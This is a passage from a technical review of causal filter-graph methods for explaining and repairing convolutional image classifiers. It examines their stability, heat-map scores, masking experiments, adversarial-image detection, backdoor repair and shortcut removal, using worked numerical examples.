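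Ahmad and colleagues also conclude that the signals in the graphs are "trustworthy", which doesn't follow, because errors would recur just as reliably. Suppose a filter passes the significance test only because the sample includes a few unusual images. It will pass again at nearly every value of $\beta$ if the images stay the same, and Ahmad and colleagues describe varying only $\beta$. If 26 filters in a layer of 512 pass by chance, nearly all 26 will recur and count towards the 98%.

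The published histograms also divide the runs into five ranges of $\beta$, each 0.1 wide, so they may show that a graph built at $\beta = 0.42$ agrees with one built at 0.48, but they cannot show that it agrees with one built at 0.05.

### New images and new training runs

A new sample of images would be a harder test. Over repeated samples, a filter's $t$ varies around its average with a standard deviation of about 1, so a filter with an average $t$ of −2 is critical in only about half the samples. A filter with an average of −3 is critical in about 85% of them, and one with an average of −5 in nearly all.

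Suppose a layer has eight filters with an average of −5 and twelve with an average of −2. Graphs built from two separate samples would each contain about 14 of these filters. They would share about 11 of the 17 that appear in at least one graph, an overlap of 65%. All 20 filters have real effects, so the disagreement would come from weak effects rather than false alarms. Varying $\beta$ on one sample would not reveal this disagreement.

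This is quick to check in a small network. Building LeNet's graph for one digit takes 23 seconds with 100 images, so building 50 graphs from random halves of those images would take about ten minutes. Ahmad and colleagues don't report such a test.

Research on language-model circuits suggests that it would be worth testing how stable the graphs are. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that a component's causal effect varies widely from one input to the next, even when computed exactly. Combining these effects over a dataset to select a circuit amplified the variation, so small changes in the data or the search settings led to very different circuits. Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely reporting how stable circuits are.

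More data can reduce only some of this variation. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish resampling, where the circuit changes with a new batch of the same kind of prompt, from rephrasing, where it changes with the wording. A better search method substantially reduced the variation from resampling. The variation from rephrasing reflected a real difference in the model, because prompts built on different templates tended to activate different circuits. Wu and colleagues also found that a circuit that matches the model well on average can match it very badly on single examples, but they attribute most of that to how the score is defined.

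Handwritten 7s could show the same pattern as rephrased prompts. If a network uses different filters for 7s with and without a crossbar, a larger sample will give a more stable average graph, but it may not describe either style well. Building a separate graph for each style would show the difference.

For 100 ImageNet classes, Anani and colleagues ranked the channels at the end of each block of a ResNet, a convolutional network, and kept the highest-ranking ones. They then used repeated selection, with 1,000 runs and a 95% threshold, to separate stable channels from unstable ones. For the class "digital watch", the stable channels responded to watch faces and dials. The unstable channels that the ordinary method had kept responded mostly to hands and wrists, which often appear in photographs of watches but aren't part of the watch.

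They then repeated the search on images from other collections. The stable circuits generally overlapped more with their ImageNet counterparts than the ordinary circuits did, but on ImageNet-O the overlap varied widely for both. At these settings, their stability guarantee covers only the addition, deletion or replacement of a single image. They also selected channels by scores such as average activation and relevance, not by cutting connections, so a path-intervention graph could be more or less stable.

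Graphs can also vary when a network is retrained. Comparing filter numbers can't measure this variation, because the order of the filters depends on the random initial weights. Filter 4 in one copy of LeNet may correspond to filter 1 in another, so an experimenter would first have to match filters by their responses to the same images. Senthil Kumar cites two 2026 studies as evidence that language-model circuits can vary across datasets or between refits of a model. Ahmad and colleagues used existing trained networks and didn't compare them with retrained copies, so their results don't show whether a second ResNet18 would give a similar graph.

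### How much the heat maps change

To compare their explanations with saliency maps, Ahmad and colleagues combined the heat maps of the critical filters in the last convolutional layer into one map for each image. They then measured how much this map changed when they added noise to the image. The measure is the local Lipschitz estimate:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\|s(x)-s(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2},$$

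where $s(x)$ is the heat map for image $x$, and $x'$ is a noisy copy of the image. The double bars stand for distance: subtract one grid from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. If the noise moves the image by a distance of 2 and the heat map by 1, the ratio is 0.5. Lower values mean a more stable map.

The supplement from Ahmad and colleagues specifies ten random runs per image and white noise with a mean of 0.1 and a spread parameter of 0.1. Because the mean isn't zero, the noisy copies are slightly brighter on average. The comparison covered LeNet on MNIST, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and four larger networks on ten ImageNet classes. The causal maps had the lowest estimates in every case, by a clear margin over the next best method.

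A map can get a low estimate without being informative. A method that shaded the centre of every image would score zero, because its map would never change. Coarse maps have a similar advantage. Each cell of ResNet18's last convolutional maps covers 1,024 pixels of a standard photograph, while most of the other methods in the comparison shade individual pixels.

If noise changes every pixel of a 224×224 saliency map independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the map moves by a distance of about $0.1\times224=22.4$. Averaging the same map over 32×32 blocks largely cancels the changes within each block, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.1/32 and the distance to 0.7. The blurred map is 32 times as stable by this measure, although it comes from the same explanation.

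Ahmad and colleagues compared their maps with RISE and occlusion, which perturb the image, and with several gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients and excitation backpropagation. A fairer comparison would also include Grad-CAM, a widely used method that, like theirs, uses the last convolutional layer. It weights each feature map by how strongly the class's score responds to it, then adds the maps together. Maps from randomly chosen filters in the same layer would also be a useful comparison, because if they were equally stable, the causal selection would not explain the advantage.

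The Lipschitz estimate also depends on the scale of the heat map. Dividing every value in a map by 100 divides its estimate by 100 without changing which regions look important. Ahmad and colleagues rescaled their maps for display but don't say whether they put the maps from all the methods on a common scale before computing the estimates.

Even a fair comparison would test the maps more than the graph, because the researchers built the graph once from validation images and kept it fixed while they added noise to the test images. The experiment doesn't show whether the search would select different filters for noisy images.

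### Whether the heat maps mark the right regions

The other score, iterative removal of features (IROF), measures how quickly the network loses confidence as someone covers the regions that a heat map marks as important:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Rank the patches by their average heat-map value.
3. Replace the highest-ranking patch with its average colour, then the next, and so on, running the network each time.
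4. Plot the class's probability as a fraction of its original value, and measure the area above the curve.

A higher score means that the probability fell sooner. Suppose that an image has four patches and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.8. These invented figures compare two heat maps:

| Patches covered | Probability, good map | Probability, poor map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
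| 1 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The area above the curve is 0.64 for the good map and 0.26 for the poor one. Both curves end at 0.08 because all the patches are covered by then, so the score depends only on the order in which they are covered. Rescaling a map doesn't change its score, and a coarse map can score well if it puts the patches in the right order.

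On this measure, the causal maps had little or no advantage over the best alternatives. For LeNet on MNIST and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, they scored about the same as excitation backpropagation and better than the other methods. Ahmad and colleagues describe all the methods as comparable on ImageNet. They conclude that only their method had both the highest stability and the highest faithfulness. A more cautious reading is that it was more stable than the best alternatives and about as faithful.

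They also observe that ConvNeXt comes out as more "trustable" than the other networks under every method. IROF isn't a good basis for that comparison, because a network's sensitivity to covered patches affects the score. If a network loses confidence as soon as anything is covered, even a randomly ranked heat map will score well.

Both scores use only the last convolutional layer of the graph, so a graph could have the wrong filters in every earlier layer and still produce good maps at the end.

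### Masking the critical filters

Ahmad and colleagues tested the filters themselves by masking them. For each of ten ImageNet classes, they ranked the critical filters in every layer by the size of their effects, masked the top share in all layers at once, and measured the network's accuracy on test images of that class. Masking less than 20% of the critical filters sharply reduced accuracy in all four networks, most clearly in ResNet18 and MobileNetV2.

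The method for choosing filters doesn't guarantee this result. The search cuts one filter's connections at a time and measures the logit, which can fall significantly without changing the predicted class. Masking shows, on images the search didn't use, that these drops together cause misclassification.

Masking half of the critical filters removed at most 3.8% of a network's units on average. A whole graph therefore contains at most about 7.6% of the units. A fifth of a graph contains at most about 1.5%, which in ResNet18 would be no more than about 60 filters. Ahmad and colleagues take the small percentage as a sign of how important the filters are.

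But Ghorbani and Zou found that removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters is enough to break it, even when the filters are chosen at random. The masking experiment also removes filters from every layer at once, so each layer receives damaged input and then loses filters of its own. Without a curve for equally many random filters, we can't tell how much of the fall is due to the choice of filters. Removing the critical filters would probably do more damage than removing random ones, and the size of the difference would show how good the selection is.

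Senthil Kumar's experiments on language models show why the control is useful. On a subject-verb agreement task, removing the circuit lowered median accuracy from 74% to 22%, while removing the same number of random connections lowered it to 62%. About 12 of the 52 points lost could therefore come from removing that many connections, regardless of which ones. On two other tasks, random removal lowered accuracy by no more than 4 points.

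The random filters should come from the same layers as the critical ones. Morcos and colleagues found that removing feature maps from early layers did more damage than removing them from later layers, so a control that draws from the whole network could be too harsh or too lenient. Senthil Kumar held the layer fixed in a test on attention heads, the components of language models that move information between words. He replaced each selected head feeding the output with another from the same layer, and median accuracy fell by 62 points, so the particular heads mattered and not just their layer.

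A further control would measure how much masking one class's filters reduces accuracy on other classes. Ahmad and colleagues report accuracy only for the class whose filters they masked, so their results don't show whether the filters masked for wolves, for example, matter for wolves in particular or for all classes. This is a real concern because in LeNet the same three first-layer filters are critical for both 3 and 8. Bau and colleagues did check this for ski resorts, and found that accuracy over all 365 scene classes barely changed.

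### A test with random controls

In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues compared selected filters with random ones in a network small enough to test thoroughly. It has three convolutional layers, with 32, 64 and 128 filters, and classifies 84.66% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. Silencing the eight filters selected for a class lowered accuracy by 38.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for random filters. Amplifying the selected filters changed the prediction to the target class in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for random filters.

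The difference in the silencing test is far too large to be explained by the number of filters. It grew as more filters were removed, from 11.2 points for three filters to 25.3 for five and 34.7 for eight. Deer were the exception among the ten classes, at only 4.7 points. Chouman and colleagues suggest that the difference is small for deer because the network has only 24 selective filters for them, compared with 29 to 57 for the other classes.

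The amplification test is more specific to a class. Multiplying the responses of random filters by 30 may well change the network's answer, but usually not to a class chosen in advance. The 76.3% success rate is therefore stronger evidence that the selected filters favour their own class. With tenfold amplification, the rate was only 44%. Chouman and colleagues call this a test of sufficiency, but the rest of the network is still running, so the test doesn't show that the eight filters could recognise the class on their own.

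Some of the evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest. The 270 amplification trials aren't independent, because they use the same 90 pairs of classes at three strengths. The figure for random selection is an average over only three selections, one of which never succeeded. The text gives 100 correctly classified images per class for the silencing test, while a table gives 1,000. The smaller number must be right, since CIFAR-10's test set has only 1,000 images per class and the network misclassifies about 15% of them.

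Chouman and colleagues also appear to have selected filters using all 10,000 test images, including those they later used to measure the damage. Separate images would have been better, but the overlap probably matters little because an average over 1,000 images barely depends on any 100 of them.

### Selectivity and causal importance

These filters came from recorded responses, not from interventions. For filter $f$, Chouman and colleagues calculated the average response to each class, divided it by the total over all ten classes to get a share $p_f(c)$, and measured selectivity as

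$$s_f=1-\frac{H(p_f)}{\log 10},\qquad H(p_f)=-\sum_c p_f(c)\log p_f(c).$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is highest when the shares are equal. A filter that responds equally to all ten classes has a selectivity of 0, and one that responds to a single class has a selectivity of 1. If a filter responds equally to dogs and cats and to nothing else, its selectivity is $1-\log2/\log10$, or 0.70.

The formula gives each filter a single value, so it can't show which class the filter is most selective for. Yet Chouman and colleagues list filter 81 in the third layer with a selectivity of 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats. They must have ranked the classes by something else, perhaps the average responses. Amplifying filter 81 to turn a dog into a cat sometimes made the network more confident that the image showed a dog, so they kept only filters for which the target class ranked first.

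It isn't clear how much a causal search adds if a ranking based on recorded responses can find filters whose removal causes a 38-point drop. Selectivity needs only one pass over the images, while a path-intervention graph needs a separate test for every filter. A significance test on the logit should have an advantage where a filter's response and its influence differ. Suppose one filter responds strongly to frogs, but its outgoing weights are so small that silencing it lowers the logit for "frog" by only 0.1. Another responds moderately to every class, and silencing it lowers the logit for "frog" by 2. Selectivity would rank the first filter higher, but the causal search would measure a much larger effect for the second.

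Even here, the causal search may pick the wrong filter for practical purposes, because the filter it picks may raise every logit equally. Accuracy depends on whether a filter raises one class's logit more than the others, and selectivity may be a rough guide to that.

The obvious experiment is to rank one network's filters by treatment effect, by selectivity and by average response, remove the same number from the top of each list, and compare the damage to the network's performance on new images. Neither Ahmad and colleagues nor Chouman and colleagues do this. Average response belongs in the comparison because filters selected for frogs tend to respond strongly to frogs, while many random filters hardly respond to them. Removing a filter that hardly responds has little effect, which may account for part of the difference in damage between removing selected filters and removing random ones.

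Older work seems to contradict the result that selective filters matter. Morcos and colleagues found that removing highly selective feature maps was no more harmful than removing unselective ones. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the more selective maps were less important, with a rank correlation of −0.428. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that deleting unselective units did more damage than deleting selective ones, and that deleting some selective units improved classification. However, the best results came from networks with both selective and unselective units.

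The conflict arises largely because the experiments measured different things. The older ones measured performance over all classes. In CIFAR-10, a loss of 38 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by less than 4 points if the other nine stay the same. If removing an unselective filter lowers accuracy by 5 points in every class, overall accuracy also falls by 5 points, so that filter looks more important. Removing a selective filter may even improve accuracy on the other classes, since the network no longer misclassifies their images as the damaged class. Leavitt and Morcos, in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), describe an earlier finding that removing selective units hurt particular classes, while gains in others often left overall accuracy unchanged.

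The number of filters removed also matters. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos discuss a study that confirmed the older result for single units but found selectivity mildly beneficial when it removed several units together. They attribute the difference to redundancy. Chouman and colleagues silenced eight filters at once, which would reveal a contribution shared by similar filters.

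The earlier finding also supports causal screening. *Selectivity considered harmful* reports that the class harmed by removing a unit wasn't always the one the unit was selective for. A filter may respond most to dogs but be needed mainly for telling cats from foxes. Recordings alone would place it in the wrong graph, but cutting its connections and measuring each class's logit could correct this.

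### Keeping only the graph

Masking the critical filters tests whether they are necessary, but not whether they are sufficient. Ahmad and colleagues don't report a test that keeps only the filters in the graph. Such a test would be severe, because a graph contains less than a tenth of the network's units, and the result would depend on whether the other units were replaced with zeros or with their average responses. The filters might still pass, since Wang and colleagues kept an average of only 13.5% of VGG16's channels and got the same top prediction for each image.

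Anani and colleagues ran the test on ResNet-101 by setting the channels outside each class's circuit to zero. They report results on ImageNet and four collections of harder or unusual images, in each case for the circuit size that gave the highest accuracy. The last column compares the stable circuits with the full network, on the assumption, as with the surrogates, that both accuracies cover the same images.

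| Images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Stable circuits | Channels in the stable circuits | Smallest possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 34% | 17% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 34% | 87% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% | 27% | 73% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% | 42% | 35% |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 98% | 42% | 17% |

The circuits were more accurate than the network they came from. As with the surrogate for LeNet5, this is evidence of a mismatch, because a circuit that recognises 94% of the images in ImageNet-A doesn't reproduce the behaviour of a network that recognises 7%. Anani and colleagues see the higher accuracy as a sign that the circuits capture the concept better.

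The way they calculated accuracy may explain much of the gain. They tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Switching off channels that support rival classes pushes the network towards that label, even if the remaining channels are poor at recognising crocodiles. Running the crocodile circuit on images of lizards and logs, and counting how often it still labelled them "crocodile", would show whether it recognises crocodiles or is merely biased towards that label.

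## Using the graph to explain and correct errors

Ahmad and colleagues suggest using a causal graph to explain and correct a classifier's mistakes. Heat maps of the critical filters may explain a mistake by showing which part of the image the filters responded to, and switching off the harmful filters may correct it without retraining. The explanations are plausible, but they rest on a handful of pictures and rely heavily on the viewer's interpretation. The evidence for the correction has a more serious gap, because a change that helps a network recognise one class can make it worse at recognising others.

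### Explaining a wrong answer

ResNet18 labelled a white wolf "Malamute" (a sled dog that looks much like a wolf). The heat maps of the top two nodes marked the animal's head and body, which Ahmad and colleagues describe as the Malamute features that explain the prediction.

The maps are some evidence that the network wasn't relying on the background. But signs of a wolf would also appear in the head and body, so the maps don't show why the network chose Malamute over white wolf. That requires measuring both logits on this photograph. Suppose they are 9 for Malamute and 8 for white wolf. If cutting the head filter's connections lowers them to 6 and 7, the prediction changes to white wolf, so the filter was decisive. If it lowers them to 7 and 6, the filter supports both classes equally and doesn't affect the choice between them, even though the heat map would be the same.

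In their supplement, Ahmad and colleagues use the graph of the true class instead. They pair images the network classified correctly with hard images it got wrong. LeNet mistook a 3 for a 7, a 5 for a 4, a 7 for a 9 and an 8 for a 5. ResNet18 mistook a goose for a house finch, a white wolf for a lion, and a house finch for a carousel. On these hard images, the critical filters' responses concentrated on the distraction.

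For the house finch, this means that filters which normally support "house finch" responded most strongly somewhere other than the bird. The network may have overlooked the bird because something else in the picture looked like a carousel, but that cause is the viewer's interpretation, since the graph for "house finch" need not include the filters that raised the logit for "carousel". Rescaling the maps also hides how strong the responses were, so a faint response to the distracting object can look as bright as a strong one. Covering the object and running the network again would test the explanation directly. If the answer changed to "house finch", the object was responsible for the mistake.

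The digits fit this account less well. A picture of a single handwritten 3 has no distracting object or background, so the "distraction" must be part of the 3 itself. It is also unclear whether the pattern occurs on cluttered images that the network classifies correctly.

### Switching off harmful filters

Ahmad and colleagues propose repairing a class by either setting its harmful filters' responses to zero or cutting only those filters' connections to critical filters in the next layer. Neither method needs retraining, which is attractive when new training data are expensive to collect. The second is less disruptive because a filter can still support other classes through its remaining connections.

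They tested masking on LeNet for all ten digits and on the four ImageNet networks for ten animal classes. For each class, they masked a growing share of its harmful filters across all layers and measured accuracy on test images. They conclude that masking these filters improves predictions for the class and corrects wrong ones.

The results appear only in a plot, which is hard to interpret. Its vertical axes run from 0.70 to 1.00 for the animals and from 0.86 to 1.00 for the digits, which limits how large any improvement could be. The accuracies are "normalized", but presumably not by the intact network's accuracy, since any improvement would then exceed 1.00. The horizontal axis refers to "noisy/irrelevant" neurons, so the masks may include neutral filters as well as harmful ones. This axis runs from 0 to 1 but has a percent sign, so its maximum could mean all of these filters or only 1%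 of them.

Small improvements for single ImageNet classes would also be uncertain. If half of the 50 validation images per class were left for testing, each image would account for 4 percentage points of accuracy. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) measured this kind of noise in a pruned vision transformer by comparing each class's accuracy loss on two halves of its 50 images. The reliability, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, was 0.70 when pruning removed 90% of the weights but only 0.49 when it removed 70%. Masking a few filters is a much milder change, so noise could be a larger part of the result.

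### The effect on other classes

Masking the filters that are harmful for wolves should, by definition, help the network recognise wolves, even if those filters help it recognise other classes. A filter that detects curled tails might be harmful for wolves but necessary for recognising Malamutes, just as the loop detector counted against "3" and for "8".

Here are invented results for a network with only these two classes, tested on 100 images of each:

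| True class | Labelled "wolf" before | Labelled "Malamute" before | Labelled "wolf" after | Labelled "Malamute" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 80 | 20 | 95 | 5 |
| Malamute | 10 | 90 | 40 | 60 |

Masking raises accuracy on wolves from 80% to 95% but lowers accuracy on Malamutes from 90% to 60%, so accuracy over both classes falls from 85% to 77.5%. The label "wolf" also becomes less reliable. Before masking, 80 of the 90 images labelled "wolf" were wolves (89%), compared with 95 of 135 afterwards (70%).

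Adding a constant to the "wolf" logit would have much the same effect, but it would not be a repair. A useful control would be to raise the constant until the network recognises 95 wolves, then count the Malamutes it still recognises. With the mask, it recognises 60. A count of 50 would therefore mean that the mask is the better method, while a count of 70 would mean that the mask removed useful evidence.

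Masking a filter can still improve the classifier. Suppose a filter responds to snow and raises the logit for "Malamute" on any snowy photograph. It would make the network worse at classifying wolves, and masking it might cause few errors on Malamutes if the network can recognise them by other features. The treatment effect on wolf images doesn't distinguish this filter from the one that detects curled tails, so an experimenter has to test masking each one on images of Malamutes.

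The right mask also depends on the image's class, which is unknown for a new image. Suppose the network mistakes a wolf for a Malamute. Applying the mask for that first answer would remove filters that oppose "Malamute" and tend to strengthen the error. One could instead run the network once with each class's mask and compare each class's logit under its own mask. But if the intact logits are 7 for wolf and 8 for Malamute, and each mask adds 2 to its own class's logit, the results are 9 and 10, and the answer is still wrong. For ImageNet, this method would also require 1,000 graphs, and 1,000 runs for each image.

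Applying the same mask to every image avoids the difficulty, but then the mask's effect on every class matters. Ahmad and colleagues report accuracy class by class, using a separate mask for each, and give no accuracies for the rival classes. Supporting the claim would require a full confusion matrix for one fixed mask, showing how often the network gives each label to images of each class. It would also require the comparison with random filters that was missing from the test of critical filters.

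*Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (2020) used confusion matrices in this way. It trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 so that each filter would serve particular classes, then removed the filters tied to one or two of them. The matrices supported the claim that the network relies on those filters to recognize those classes. The experiment removed helpful filters rather than harmful ones, but a confusion matrix would also show whether a repair had moved errors from one class to another.

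### Detecting manipulated images

An adversarial image is an image someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier get it wrong. *CausAdv* tries to detect such images from the effects of removing filters. It flags suspicious images but doesn't correct the classifier's answer, so it can use the predicted class without knowing the true one.

For each class, the method chooses a prototype, the image that the network assigns to the class with the highest probability. It then removes the filters of the last convolutional layer one at a time and records how far the probability falls, which gives a list of 512 numbers for VGG16. For a new image, it computes the same list for the predicted class and compares it with the prototype's. The idea is that classifying a real goose should depend on roughly the same filters as classifying the prototype goose,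 whereas classifying an altered picture of something else as a goose should not.

CausAdv has four tests. An image is suspicious if:

- very few filters, or none, lower the probability when removed;
- its list correlates poorly with the prototype's;
- unusually few filters have an effect of exactly zero;
- its most important filters aren't among the prototype's most important ones.

The main results use the correlation test. On ImageNet, an image passed if its predicted class was among the five classes whose prototypes correlated best with it. The experiment used 6,000 images and five attacks. FGSM uses the network's gradients to change all the pixels in a single step, while BIM and PGD take many smaller steps. C&W searches for a small change that causes a misclassification, and Square tries random changes to square regions. A targeted attack must produce a chosen wrong class, while an untargeted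 attack succeeds with any wrong class.

| Attack | Attacks that succeeded (targeted / untargeted) | Altered images detected (targeted / untargeted) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91% / 94% | 91% / 82% |
| PGD | 93% / 90% | 86% / 83% |
| BIM | 93% / 96% | 100% / 100% |
| C&W | 33% / 36% | 66% / 68% |
| Square | – / 58% | – / 66% |

The test also flagged 29.8% of the unaltered images, so most of its alarms would be false where attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 images were targeted FGSM attacks, the test would catch 91 of them and raise about 2,950 false alarms. Only 3% of its alarms would be correct. The 75% precision reported for this attack is for equal numbers of altered and unaltered images.

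On CIFAR-10, the false alarm rate was lower (10.1%), and detection ranged from 70% to 88%. But most of the attacks failed. Targeted FGSM succeeded on 983 of 10,000 images, and CausAdv flagged 8,456, so at least 7,473 of the flagged images were unsuccessful attacks. CausAdv may be responding partly to image distortion rather than to the success of the attack. Testing it on images with random noise of the same size would help separate the two.

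The network's high confidence may explain the perfect score against BIM. After this attack, removing any filter left the probability unchanged, which CausAdv interprets as a complete absence of causal features. A very confident network would give the same result. Suppose there are two classes and the winner leads by 20 logits. Removing a filter that adds 2 logits to the lead reduces it to 18, but the probability changes by only about 0.00000001. With an initial lead of 2, removing the same filter would lower the probability from 0.88 to 0.50. If this happened, the filters still mattered but the measure did not detect their effect, and an attacker could avoid detection by stopping at a moderate level of confidence.

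The other tests have narrower uses. Counting filters with zero effect worked only on CIFAR-10. Even there, 8,997 of the unaltered images had more than 100 such filters, but so did 7,000 of the 10,000 images altered by untargeted PGD. Comparing the most important filters separated altered from unaltered images on ImageNet, but at most 1,675 of the 6,000 unaltered images passed, so this test alone would reject at least 72% of them.

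### Repair by changing weights

Causal analysis can also be the first step of a repair, followed by a search for better weights. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, introduced a method of this kind called CARE. It sets each hidden unit to a fixed value and measures the average amount of some unwanted behaviour, then selects the 10% of units with the largest effects. A search algorithm adjusts those units' weights to minimise

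$$(1-\alpha)\,U+\alpha\,(1-\text{accuracy}),$$

where $U$ is the rate of the unwanted behaviour and $\alpha$ sets how much accuracy matters in comparison. The second term penalises a repair that damages the rest of the network's work, which is what masking by class lacks. The result is also a single network for all images, so nobody has to know an image's class in advance.

In one test, Sun and colleagues repaired backdoors in three convolutional networks, which classified traffic signs, handwritten digits and clothing. To create such a backdoor, an attacker adds a small white square to some training images and gives them all the same label. The trained network then gives that label to almost any image with the square. The repairs reduced the backdoor's success rate from over 98% to below 1%. Accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points for traffic signs and 0.4 for digits, and rose by 0.6 for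 clothing.

Sun and colleagues also ran the comparison with random units that the masking experiment needs. Repairing the units chosen by intervention reduced the backdoor's success by 99.5% on average, compared with 6.4% for random units and 27% for units chosen by gradient. Letting the search change every weight achieved only a 36% reduction in the same time, because there were too many weights to search. They attribute the advantage over gradients to causation as opposed to correlation. But a gradient also measures a causal effect, that of a very small change to a unit, so the comparison is better described as one between large and small interventions.

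However, CARE's results provide little evidence about repairing filters. In the convolutional networks, Sun and colleagues adjusted only the fully connected layers, reasoning that convolutional layers tend to extract local features such as edges and textures. They also measured success with a reconstruction of the white square rather than the original, which might therefore still work to some extent.

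Vares and Johnson (2025) reviewed CARE and related methods in *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*. They report that these methods require heavy computation and face a trade-off between fixing the misbehaviour and keeping the original accuracy. A later method, CCBR, uses counterfactuals to trace faulty neurons, but it also lost accuracy in some cases. The field has no standard benchmark, so it is hard to say which method repairs best.

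### Removing a known shortcut

Recent work on editing image classifiers often starts with a shortcut, a feature that accompanies a class in the training images without being part of it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined seven ImageNet classes with known shortcuts, such as graffiti for "freight car". For each class, it built a circuit from one image, identified the shortcut's node by inspection and switched it off. It then tested the network on images with only the shortcut and on images with the real object, and reported less reliance on the shortcut with minimal loss in overall accuracy. Testing on both is better than measuring accuracy on freight cars alone, which might even fall when the network stops using graffiti.

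Someone still has to recognise the node as graffiti. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates this step for another vision transformer. It looks for features that strongly influence a class but rarely occur with the class's main concept in less biased images. It gives examples for "freight car" and "hummingbird". A filter graph measures a feature's influence on the class, but not how often the feature occurs with the object in other images.

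Anani and colleagues suggest that the unstable channels in the "digital watch" circuit are "actively harmful", because leaving them out made the circuit 34% smaller and raised its accuracy by 26%. But that accuracy, like the masking results, was measured only on images of the circuit's own class.

Other methods edit the classifier without tracing a circuit. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) treats the shortcut as a fictitious class. It trains part of a copy of the network to recognise that class, which concentrates the shortcut in an identifiable connection, and then neutralises the shortcut by editing a single weight. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) shifts a network's internal activations to change how the network handles an entire class. Some of these edits need no training, and others take less than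 1.5 seconds to train.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report the accuracies needed to judge such a correction. Their method, Evidence Reset, replaces the activations at a shortcut's location in one layer with a reconstruction of what the network would have computed without the shortcut. They tested it on Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the kind of bird, and UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object are shortcuts. The figures below are averages over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The worst group is the combination of class and shortcut with the lowest accuracy.

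| Images and network | All images | Worst group | Images where the shortcut helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, original | 96.8% | 75.8% | 98.1% |
| Waterbirds, corrected | 96.3% | 93.8% | 97.2% |
| UrbanCars, original | 94.7% | 47.7% | 98.3% |
| UrbanCars, corrected | 94.6% | 77.3% | 96.5% |

The correction slightly lowers accuracy on images where the shortcut helps and greatly raises it where the shortcut misleads. Average accuracy alone would not show either effect. The method requires the shortcut's location in each image. Training that focuses on the worst group had already reached 91.0% on Waterbirds, so only part of the gain is unique to this method.

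The choice of layer also mattered. In ResNet-50, replacing the activations at the shortcut's location usually stopped undoing its effect about 60 to 65% of the way through the network, by which point the shortcut's influence had spread to other parts of the image. Correcting an earlier layer gave a worst-group accuracy 6 to 7 points higher than the best correction after that stage. Masking a filter is less vulnerable to this spread because it removes the filter's responses everywhere in the image. But if the shortcut's influence has also spread to other filters, masking one filter in a late layer would leave much of that influence in place.
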